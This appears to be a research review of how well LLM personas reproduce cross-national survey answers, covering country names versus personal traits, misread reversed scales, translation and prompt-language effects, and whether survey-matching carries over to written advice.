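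The excess correlations have persisted in recent models. That audit covered 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither an instruction to avoid biased answering nor examples of real people's answers eliminated the excess. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting to save money, but when they raised it for six models, only GPT-5.4's answers changed by clearly more than chance would explain.

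GPT-6.1-Sol, released later, had the strongest excess correlations of the three models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. This may be partly because it answered all of a persona's questions in one go and could match its later answers to its earlier ones. Long questionnaires can also skew the answers. Contreras cites a 2024 study in which models gave more flattering answers as the questions accumulated, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, with larger shifts in more capable models. Asking each question in a separate conversation would avoid both effects, but the prompt would then need enough detail to keep the persona consistent across conversations.

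## Does a persona carry more than the name of the country?

Many persona prompts give a respondent's age, education, income and politics as well as a country. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang added and removed such details separately to find out which help. The country's name accounted for most of the models' success in distinguishing countries, and the models could barely distinguish people within a country.

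### Adding one detail at a time

Chuyao Wang drew 685 respondents from each of the 30 countries in the eleventh round of the European Social Survey. Wang described each respondent to a model in English and had the model answer 42 questions on subjects such as trust, happiness, immigration and health. For each question, the study correlates the 30 simulated country averages with the 30 real ones, then takes the median correlation across the questions. The real averages contain little sampling noise, since averages from two random halves of the respondents correlate at 0.98. The simulated averages are noisier, and two identical runs gave correlations that typically differed by 0.06.

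With only gender, age and birth year in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B had a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and a prompt with the country alone did equally well. A profile with 20 traits, including the country, reached only 0.44. Adding political details to the short profile lowered the correlation, and so did adding education, work and income, mainly because of household income. These details still affected the model's answers. The full profile increased the spread of the simulated country averages from 22% to 28% of the real spread, but did not improve the order of the countries.

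Unsurprisingly, personal traits add little to country averages. Suppose women trust the police 0.2 points more than men do, and make up 51% of one country and 53% of another. The larger share of women raises the second country's average by 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 points. European countries have similar mixes of men and women, so even a perfect model would gain almost no information about their averages from this trait.

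Some traits also reveal the country indirectly. When Chuyao Wang removed the country's name from the full profile, a simple classifier still identified the country 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. It relied mostly on the wording of education, marital status and main activity. Even without the name, the median correlation was 0.40 on the 29 questions whose scales run in the usual direction.

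In another test, every profile named the wrong country. On those 29 questions, the correlation with the respondents' real countries fell from 0.56 with the right name to 0.34, so the model was using the name. Yet the answers matched the named countries hardly any better than the real ones. The name is therefore enough to produce rough national differences when it stands alone, but it does not simply override everything else in a long profile.

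### Country rankings in reverse

These personas had ranked countries almost backwards on attitudes to homosexuality, with a correlation of −0.82. Confusion about the two ends of the scale seemed a possible cause, and Chuyao Wang confirmed it with an experiment. The survey asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with 1 meaning "agree strongly" and 5 meaning "disagree strongly". Respondents see these labels on a card, but the model was given only "1-5". It apparently treated high numbers as agreement, so personas from tolerant countries chose high numbers.

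In 13 of the 42 questions, the scale is reversed, meaning it runs against the direction of the question. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, 10 of which were among these 13. Chuyao Wang repeated 22 questions with both ends of the scale labeled in words. Without the labels, adding the country's name improved the ranking on normal questions and worsened it on reversed ones. With them, it improved the ranking on every normal question and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones in the main comparison. The median correlation for the full profile was 0.65 with labels, compared with 0.32 in a run without them. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same interaction between labels and country names.

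When a language model misreads a question's scale, the question's loading in the measurement model has the wrong sign. The language model may correctly associate Sweden with tolerance but still give answers that indicate intolerance. The 0.52 therefore understates what a country's name can contribute. The experiments with single traits also used unlabeled scales, so they may understate what those traits can contribute.

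The misread scales could also explain why the model did well on trust in institutions but badly on health, income and safety after dark, since the questions it got backwards on those three subjects all had reversed scales. The difference therefore may not support the study's suggestion that models know what people say publicly about a country but not what its residents report about themselves.

### People within a country

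Within each country, Chuyao Wang also correlated the simulated answers with those of the real people behind the profiles. The median correlation was at most 0.028 in all four combinations of model and prompt. It made no detectable difference whether the prompt asked Qwen to be the person or to predict the person's answer.

The profiles contained more information than that. A regression on age, gender, years of education, household income and left-right position reached a correlation of 0.210 within countries. Because the regression learned from the respondents' answers, 0.210 indicates the most these traits can predict, and a researcher without survey data might not reach it. Even that limit is low, since it corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

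Part of the models' failure was noise. When Chuyao Wang ran the same prompts twice, 95% of the variation between personas within a country turned out to be random. If only 5% is stable, then

observed correlation = correlation of the stable part × √0.05

and an observed 0.028 corresponds to about 0.125. Averaging many replies from each persona could therefore bring the correlation closer to that figure, though not up to the regression's. Labelling the scales also helped, raising the correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions.

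A model can reproduce a country's averages well without being able to tell its people apart. Across the 42 questions, the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. The correlation with individuals within each country was 0.014 for the Swiss and 0.077 for Israelis, the highest of any country.

### The average of the neighbours

A researcher may not need a language model to estimate country averages. Chuyao Wang predicted each country's average from those of the other countries in its region. The median correlation was 0.55, hardly better than the 0.52 for a prompt with only the country's name. But the predictions were much closer to the real values, with a typical error of 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18.0% for the full personas. The regional average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Adding national income per head raised the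 correlation to 0.62.

The model's answers to a given question were too high or too low for nearly every country, and this constant shift made up much of the personas' error. Removing these shifts would cut the error by roughly 60%, to about 7% of the scale, but a researcher would need some real answers to measure them. The neighbours' average is available only if someone has already asked the same question in nearby countries. Personas could be useful for ranking countries on questions that nobody has asked there.

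### Larger models and richer descriptions

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B have about 7 and 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may make better use of personal details. Naming a country helps larger models, as Daryani and colleagues found with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) also tests country prompts on frontier models, including GPT-5.4. But nobody seems to have repeated Chuyao Wang's experiment with single traits on models this large.

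The closest large-scale test, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, found almost the opposite pattern. Eight leading models played the roles of about 70,000 people from 74 countries, in 42 languages, and answered questions about economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. The models reproduced many of the differences by gender, age and cognitive ability, but they matched the human data less closely for countries than for individuals. GPT-4o, the best of them at the country level, reproduced only 13 of 35 published relationships between countries' preferences and facts such as national income.

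The models' size is only one possible reason for the contrast with the European results. People write much more about which countries trust their police than about which are patient. The preference survey also covers far more of the world, and the models did better for economically developed countries. Even so, the study shows that a persona can carry information beyond its country, although the agreement with individuals was modest.

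Even with Claude Opus 5.5, demographic traits alone are a weak guide to individuals, as Park and colleagues found. People's answers to other questions seem to help more than a longer list of traits. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas built from material outside the survey's subject rarely did better than a prompt with a single attribute. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch in subject and to errors in inferring people's demographic traits. Personas built from answers within the survey's subject improved steadily as the researchers added questions.

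In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, prompts that described a person's values worked substantially better than prompts that listed the same person's survey answers. Adding a nationality also helped the lists much more than the descriptions.

A description of a person's values may reveal their country without naming it. *ExpertIVS* (2026) removed all demographic details from such descriptions and had a model reconstruct those details. Its accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons. Country was the easiest trait to recover, and the model identified Germans every time. A value persona that works without a country's name may therefore still depend on what the model associates with that country.

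### Personas of Americans and Singaporeans

If all the respondents come from one country, only their other traits can distinguish the personas. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues used only American respondents from the World Values Survey. They asked two small models 31 questions, once with no persona and once with a persona built from up to eight traits of a real respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the respondent's, without and with the persona. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

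| Respondents | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0 → 36.6 | 39.1 → 39.8 |
| Low income (about 500 people) | 34.7 → 36.6 | 36.9 → 38.5 |
| Medium income (about 1,600) | 37.9 → 36.7 | 39.8 → 40.3 |
| Unemployed (181) | 34.7 → 36.5 | 36.9 → 39.2 |
| Lower education (45) | 32.9 → 36.2 | 33.7 → 36.1 |
| Higher education (about 1,150) | 38.4 → 37.5 | 41.3 → 41.3 |
| Buddhists (27) | 34.7 → 36.0 | 40.9 → 38.3 |

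The overall changes were not statistically significant. Taday Morocho and colleagues emphasise that personas redistribute errors, with the largest changes in small groups such as Buddhists, where chance also has the most influence. More encouragingly, the personas improved the match for poorer, less educated and unemployed people, whom both models had initially matched worst. Llama's gap between people with low and medium incomes almost disappeared, partly because its match for those with medium incomes got worse. None of these group changes was significant either, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the pattern needs testing on current models.

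*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the most common answer in each social group in Singapore instead of individuals' answers. The study divided 2,012 World Values Survey respondents into 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, separately and in pairs. A typical prompt described a Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist. On 48 of the groups, GPT-4.1 gave the most common answer 57.4% of the time, while seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 45.0%.

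The researchers then trained the open models on the other 50 groups. For example, a model might learn the answers of Malays and of people aged 55 to 64 separately, and then have to answer as a Malay aged 55 to 64. Accuracy on the new combinations rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points. Sailor2-8B, a model built for Southeast Asia, improved from 35.6% to 72.0% and overtook GPT-4.1.

The training generalised to new combinations of traits, but the test used the same 214 questions as the training. On 49 of them, every group had the same most common answer. A model could therefore have gained considerable accuracy by learning what most Singaporeans answer, without learning how the groups differ. The gains also carried over only weakly to written replies. An AI judge compared the models' replies with those of GPT-4.1. Training raised the open models' average success rate by 2.2 points for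 expressing the right value and by 1.1 points overall.

Before training, the open models were better at portraying young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than Malays, Indians and older people. Training improved accuracy for every group in the two sets the researchers detail, but some groups gained more than others. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy and gained the least, rising from 39.7% to 55.2%. Indian Hindus gained 22.6 points and ended at 66.9%, almost level with Chinese Protestants.

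Tan and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gaps between groups in accuracy but widened the gaps in the size of their errors. The second finding depends on their formula, which divides the gap between the best and worst groups by the worst group's error. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, errors ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 of the scale before training and from 0.145 to 0.215 afterwards. The gap therefore shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26% to 33% of the worst group's error. Older Malays still had the largest error after training.

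### Is a country a cultural group?

Singapore's religious and ethnic divisions raise the question of whether a country is the right unit. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Wightman, Bied and De Bie, summarises the dispute. In 2011, Fischer and Schwartz argued that values vary much more within countries than between them. In 2021, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues argued that nations are powerful cultural units around which people organise, and that they have a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions shared across the world.

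Both sides' numbers can be right, because surveys can measure national averages reliably even when country is a weak guide to an individual's answers. Country accounts for an estimated 4% of the variation in answers to the short Schwartz questionnaire. If the total variance is set to 1, the variance between countries is 0.04, while the average of 1,000 people from one country has a sampling variance of only about 0.001 (0.96/1,000). But if two countries' averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart, twice the standard deviation of country averages, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will score above one from the lower-scoring country only about 61% of the time. Akaliyski and colleagues could accept this and still argue that other labels, such as age or religion, are even less informative.

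Wightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using 50,116 respondents from the same round of the European Social Survey that Chuyao Wang used. Ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about values and opinions without being given a persona. The researchers calculated how closely each respondent agreed with each model, then tried to predict this alignment score from the respondent's country, from 15 social characteristics such as education, income and religion, or from both.

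Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in alignment, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics complemented each other, and together they explained between 27.8% and 42.8%. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar social make-up hardly changed the differences between countries. Allowing the effects of social characteristics to vary by country improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that the same social divisions matter across much of Europe.

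The results changed when the researchers used only the 21 Schwartz questions. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, country then explained much less than social characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about current issues reflect a country's politics and media, while Schwartz's questions are about more abstract values. A country's name may therefore be a reasonable guide to opinions on gay couples adopting children but a poor one to how much someone cares about tradition.

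These percentages measure people's agreement with a model, not their values. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, respondents with opposite views who choose 1 and 5 get the same alignment score. This matters most for models that tend to answer near the middle of the scale, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, because their alignment scores partly reflect how extreme a respondent's answers are. The researchers checked for this effect and concluded it did not explain their main findings.

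The share attributed to country may also include measurement error, because the analysis counts any shift caused by translation as a national difference. Davidov and colleagues had already found that the Schwartz questions had equal loadings but not equal intercepts across 20 countries, although Wightman and colleagues cite earlier tests as evidence that the questions are comparable enough across Europe. The same problem affects the correlation of 0.52 in Chuyao Wang's experiment, because a model that has learned a country's published averages will reproduce translation effects along with the values.

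## Does the language of the questions change the result?

Both people and models can answer differently depending on the language of the questions. When researchers prompt a model in each country's own language, its answers differ more between countries, but only part of the added difference matches survey results.

### How survey teams translate

Survey teams try to catch translation errors before the interviews begin. *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, from the European Values Study, describes how teams translated the study's 2017 questionnaire, which had to stay comparable with the World Values Survey. Two or more translators work independently, then go over their drafts with a reviewer and settle on one version. An adjudicator checks this version against the master questionnaire. The team also pretests it and documents the decisions made along the way.

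The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys recommend this kind of teamwork. They no longer recommend back-translation, in which another translator turns the text back into the original language for comparison. A word-for-word translation can pass that check and still sound odd to respondents. Dorer (2011) describes an earlier safeguard, developed by Janet Harkness in the 1990s, in which translators try translating a draft of the source questionnaire and report problems while its authors can still change the wording.

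Even carefully translated questions may not be comparable across languages. Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, tested the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey, which has strict translation rules. At least one value failed partial scalar invariance in 73% of 30 country pairs with different languages, and in 50% of 16 pairs with the same language, such as Germany and Austria. At least two values failed in 33% of the different-language pairs and 13% of the same-language pairs. Translation probably explains part of the difference, but the samples of pairs are small, and countries that share a language often share much else. A common language also does not guarantee comparable averages, since half of the same-language pairs failed on at least one value.

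### The same questionnaire in two languages

Harzing (2005), in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, ran an experiment with 3,419 students in 24 countries. In each country, half the students received the questionnaire in English and half in their own language, and they could not choose which. The 68 questions covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing courses. Answers differed less between countries on the English questionnaire for 64 of the questions, and significantly less for 58.

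One item stated that people should work hard and sacrifice enjoyment to accomplish important things. Its F-value, which compares the differences between countries with those among students in the same country, was 19.1 when the questions were in the students' native languages and 3.4 when they were in English. A value of about 1 would mean that the countries differed no more than expected by chance.

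Harzing attributes the pattern to cultural accommodation, the idea that people who answer in English adjust their answers towards the culture they associate with the language. If so, English questionnaires hide real differences. But the 18 translations may also have created differences. If countries' real averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each translation shifts its country's average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages in the native languages will have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. Harzing argues that errors in single questions or languages would hardly affect the overall pattern. But these random errors don't cancel out, because they tend to push the averages apart on every question.

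The gap was only slightly smaller for the questions about choosing courses, which have little to do with culture. Translation errors or students' limited confidence in English could explain this at least as well as accommodation could.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. Harzing reviews six that gave the same bilingual people a questionnaire in both languages. Two found differences, one found them in a subgroup, and three found none. People in these six studies may have remembered their first answers and tried to be consistent. Of five studies that gave each person the questionnaire in only one language, four found differences and the fifth found very minor ones.

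### Anchoring vignettes

Even with a perfect translation, response styles can differ between groups. Anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that all respondents rate, can correct for this. Menold and colleagues gave refugees vignettes from the World Health Survey. In one, Martina shares a hospital room with four people and uses a toilet that is occasionally dirty. In another, Anne has her own room and a shared bathroom that staff clean frequently.

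Suppose three refugees rate the cleanliness of both hospitals and of the clinic they last visited, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good):

| | Martina's hospital | Own clinic | Anne's hospital | Rescaled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| First Arabic speaker | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Second Arabic speaker | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rescaled answer is the clinic's position relative to the two hospitals: below Martina's (1), level with it (2), between the two (3), level with Anne's (4) or above it (5). The English speaker and the first Arabic speaker give raw ratings one point apart, but both place their clinic between the two hospitals. The two Arabic speakers give their clinics the same raw rating, but the second had the better experience.

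A vignette about values might describe a man who prays only on holidays, and ask how important God is to him. Responses to such vignettes could reveal that people in one country prefer extreme answers, as in Sokolov's example. The method assumes that people judge the man by the same standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands the description in the same way. The second assumption depends on how well the vignettes are translated. Vignettes also cannot repair a question whose meaning changes in translation, like the Vietnamese item on working mothers.

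### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Researchers can convey a persona's nationality by naming a country or by translating the prompt, and *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) compared the two methods. The most extensive recent evidence on combining them comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). In an English prompt, they named a society and asked four models for the average rating its respondents would give, so the models were predicting answers rather than playing a persona.

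Within a society, the models estimated fairly well which scenarios people find more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at estimating how societies differ. For the average scenario, their estimates varied only 43–49% as much between societies as the survey averages did, and the correlation between the two was 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5's correlation was highest for kissing (0.62) and lowest for talking (0.07).

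The survey samples were not representative, and on average 70% of the respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 about students instead of people in general hardly improved its estimates. The survey also used 41 translated questionnaires, which is a more serious complication. Some of the variation in the answers may come from the translations, and a model prompted in English cannot reproduce that variation.

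Eriksson and colleagues then repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages used in the survey. In the table, "variation" is the variation between societies in a model's estimates, as a percentage of the variation in the survey. "Recovery" is how much a model's estimate changes, on average, for each point by which a society really differs from the others. The first number in each cell is for English prompts and the second is for local-language prompts.

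| Model | Variation | Correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% → 58% | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% → 72% | 0.15 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% → 82% | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% → 58% | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.57 |

The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, and none of these reductions was clearly distinguishable from zero. Claude's variation doubled, but its recovery rose by only about a third. If the local languages had only enlarged the differences Claude already estimated, recovery would have doubled too. Much of the new variation therefore did not match differences between the societies.

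### Four societies in four languages

When each society appears only in its own language, a researcher cannot tell whether a change comes from the society or from the language. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in Portuguese, Chinese, German and Turkish, in all 16 combinations. This design makes it possible to split an estimate into three parts:

estimate = effect of the society + effect of the language + effect of their match

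If a Turkish prompt lowers the estimates for all four societies, the cause is the language itself. If it lowers only the estimate for Turkey, the match between language and society matters, perhaps because Turkish text contains information about Turkey that the English prompt didn't bring out.

Prompting in each society's own language increased the variation between the four societies by 22 to 39 percentage points for every model except GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the increase disappeared when the prompts for all four societies were in the same language, so it came entirely from using a different language for each. For Claude, more than half the increase remained when the language was the same.

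It is less clear whether the extra variation was accurate. Recovery changed by −0.07 for GPT-5, 0.16 for GPT-5.4, 0.00 for Claude and 0.05 for Gemini, and no gain exceeded its standard error. With four societies, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement, but the results give little reason to think that models represent a country more accurately when questioned in that country's language.

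Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation or prompt language can't explain a gap between them. For each point by which the two countries differed in the survey, the models' estimates differed by −0.02 to 0.10 points when prompted in English and by −0.19 to 0.06 points when prompted in Arabic. No model recovered the surveyed difference in either language. However, this is only one pair of countries, and sampling error in the survey would push these figures towards zero.

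### Prompts that name no country

Some studies change the language without naming a country, to isolate the effect of language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 acts are, such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence. They used the original wording of the WVS and the European Values Study in each survey language. The answers varied considerably between languages, but answers in related languages were not clearly similar.

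The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of rich Western democracies, so they understated how much other countries differ from these democracies. People in nearly all countries reject political violence, but the model's answers on it were more spread out than theirs. A local-language prompt can therefore create national differences that hardly exist among people.

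The method also gives each language a single set of scores, so Jordan, Egypt and five other countries surveyed in Arabic all receive the same scores, and Mexico and Argentina share another set. Vicario and colleagues deliberately chose a model from a widely used older generation, so newer models may behave differently.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models psychological questionnaires with 112 subscales in eight languages. On 43 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference, which would be about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. In Japanese and Chinese, the models scored about 9% higher on a measure of perfectionism.

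These deviations might reflect cultural differences in the training text, but Xie and colleagues used machine translation and checked only a sample of it by hand, so some may come from translation errors. The researchers also assume that bilingual people answer consistently across languages, which Harzing's results give reason to doubt. No people took the tests in the eight languages, so the study cannot show how much larger the models' deviations are than people's.

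Models also have answering habits that depend on the language. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. In English, the models leaned towards answering "no", and most did so even when "no" meant agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Value questionnaires may produce different habits, but a difference between English and German personas on yes/no questions could come from a habit like this. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models also preferred "somewhat important" to its near-synonym "moderately important" when answering WVS questions, so a translator's choice between two equally good labels could shift a model's answers.

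### English or the local language?

Comparisons of personas with survey data can be misleading whether the prompts are in English or the local language. English prompts give every persona the same wording, which removes translation differences that are still present in the human data. Local-language prompts match the wording that respondents saw, but they add differences in how the model responds in each language.

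Suppose Jordanians would average 3.0 on a question as worded in English, but a stronger word in the Arabic translation raises their average to 3.5. A persona that portrays their values accurately will answer 3.0 in English, 0.5 below the Arabic survey result. In Arabic, the stronger word may raise the persona's answer by the same 0.5, but if the model also tends to answer 0.4 points higher in Arabic, the persona will answer 3.9. If the model instead tended to answer 0.5 points lower in Arabic, the persona would answer 3.0 in both languages, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the translation made no difference.

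Someone who only wants to predict survey answers can try both languages and keep the one with the smaller error. Measuring values requires separating the effect of the translation from the model's own tendencies. Testing every society's persona in every language is not enough, because this measures how far Arabic shifts a model's answers but not how much of that shift would also appear in people's answers.

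A researcher could separate the model's response to language from people's own by adding a human experiment like Harzing's. She would randomly assign bilingual Jordanians to the Arabic or English questionnaire, and give both versions to personas of the same people. If Arabic raised the people's answers by 0.5 points and the personas' by 0.9, the model would account for the extra 0.4. Asking Swedish personas in Arabic as well would show whether the extra 0.4 applies to every persona. If it does, it would cancel out in comparisons made entirely in Arabic. The main weakness is that Jordanians who are fluent in English may not be typical of their country.

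Anchoring vignettes could help with the part of the problem that comes from scale use, but no published study seems to have had models rate them. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) comes closest. It compares a model's written answer with an anchor statement for each point on the scale and assigns the answer to the point whose statement is most similar in meaning. Anchors that described behaviour in everyday language worked much better than formal survey phrases. The method avoids relying on the model's own numerical ratings, but it does not show what a 4 means in those ratings.

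A researcher could test whether language changes the result by having a Jordanian persona rate itself and several described people in both Arabic and English. If Arabic raised all the ratings by the same amount, rescaling the self-rating against the other ratings would give the same answer in both languages, as long as no rating hit the end of the scale. Real Jordanians would have to rate themselves and the same described people before the researcher could compare their rescaled answers with the persona's.

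## Does matching survey answers carry over to how a model behaves?

Steering depends on the assumption that a model that gives a group's survey answers will also write and advise in ways that suit the group. Few studies test this directly. Naming a country changes what a model writes, but there is little evidence that a good match on a survey predicts how well the writing suits people there. Even people's own questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what they consider important in a particular situation.

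### Answering as, adapting to and forecasting

A user who wants a model to take account of Jordan can ask for three things. She can tell it to answer as a Jordanian, which is a persona prompt, ask it to forecast what Jordanians would say, or mention that she is Jordanian and expect it to adapt to her. A persona succeeds if it answers as a Jordanian might, and a forecast succeeds if it is accurate. Adapting succeeds if it helps the user, who may disagree with most Jordanians. If she asks for advice about a divorce, the model can't work out what to recommend from the share of Jordanians who consider divorce unjustifiable.

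In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested whether the three requests are interchangeable. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada, and collected 21,008 answers. One version of the prompt named no country. The others added the local equivalent of "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" The researchers then calculated

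improvement = distance of default answer from people's answers − distance of prompted answer from people's answers

The default is the model's answer in English with no country named, and distances range from 0 to 1. The table shows the average improvement, which is negative where the prompt moved the model away from the survey.

| Model | Local language only | User from the country | Persona | Forecast |
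|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasts came closest to human answers for every model except Claude, whose results hardly depended on the request. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, forecasts beat personas in all 13 combinations. Three of the models improved most on Jordan. Qwen's forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its default answers. Improvements were largest on religion and smallest on topics like trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

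GPT-5.4's forecasts reduced its distance from people's answers only from 0.343 to 0.270, but much of the remaining distance may be unavoidable. The model had to choose a single option, which the researchers compared with the whole distribution of human answers. If people divide evenly over the four options of an ordered question, even the best single option is on average a third of the scale away from their answers.

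Like other alignment scores, this one can be higher when a model predicts the most common answer than when it answers as a persona whose responses vary as people's do. But every prompt ended with an instruction to pick the option that "best matches your view" if unsure, which suits answering as a persona better than predicting.

The weak results for "I am from Jordan" are not clearly a failure. A Jordanian who asks a model for its views on religion has given it no obvious reason to change its answer, and a change might be flattery. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on what the model should do, and they did not ask it for help with a task, where adapting would matter most. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. In the reasoning it examined, models relaxed the norm mainly when both people shared the preference, when little was at stake,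 or when the preference concerned comfort, autonomy or practicality. Even if a model can describe Jordanian customs accurately, it still has to judge whether a particular user wants to follow them.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

In a survey, a model chooses an option, but users usually want text. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of response on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the local custom is to put it aside and open it later. Three open models either chose between two actions or gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice followed the documented custom.

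With the country named, the models chose the customary action in 75.6–87.3% of cases but recommended it freely in only 58.2–74.5%. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how models behave in open-ended tasks. However, a model that knows nothing will still choose correctly half the time. If a model knows the custom in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, then

share correct = k + (1 − k)/2

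On this assumption, the three models' scores imply that they knew the custom in 51%, 67% and 75% of cases, compared with 58%, 63% and 75% for free advice. Guessing would then explain almost the whole gap.

The results are less reassuring when the prompt states only a value. For the Thai custom of criticising a colleague indirectly, the prompt gave the value of avoiding harm or offence to others. Gemma-3-12B then chose the customary action in 94.1% of cases but recommended it in only 60.8% when giving free advice, a gap too large for guessing to explain. Adding the country to the prompt raised the second figure to 77.8%. A model can therefore be given the right value and still fail to recommend what people in a particular country do. This is a problem for steering models with survey answers, because surveys measure values but seldom record customs.

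Training on World Values Survey data alone can also make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge, as Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives*. Adding encyclopedia text and descriptions of social situations made the portrayals more distinct, but its effect on other tasks varied. In Singapore, training on survey answers improved written replies only slightly. The hiring test by Khan and colleagues showed that behaviour needs to be tested in several formats.

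### Do personas act on the values they state?

In *Exploring the value-action gap*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lakerveld (2026) gave six open models 616 dilemmas, one for each combination of 56 Schwartz values and 11 topics. In one dilemma, the director of a fellowship programme must weigh applicants' achievements against their background and potential. Each model rated its agreement with the value of equality in this context on a six-point scale. Separately, it chose among six actions, three that served the value and three that opposed it.

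Each of the twelve personas was a list of positions on ten variables based on the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as religiosity and social trust, with no nationality or life story. Moderate personas were near the centre of the map and extreme ones at its edges, while mixed personas combined views from opposite sides, such as belief in God and acceptance of abortion. The table shows the range across the six models. Distance is the gap between the stated value and the chosen action, from 0 to 2. The match rate, an F1 score, is higher when value and action fall on the same side more often.

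| Persona | Distance | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56–0.67 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Moderate | 0.38–0.51 | 0.60–0.72 |
| Extreme | 0.49–0.66 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Mixed | 0.56–0.69 | 0.62–0.78 |

Lakerveld concludes that personas generally reduce the gap between values and actions, most clearly for personas whose views fit together. The improvement for moderate personas is doubtful, though, because they tend to choose options near the middle of both scales, and these can't be far apart. If the six options are evenly spaced, a persona that picked at random from the middle four would have an average distance of 0.5, which is smaller than any model's average without a persona. The match rate for moderate personas fell slightly in all six models.

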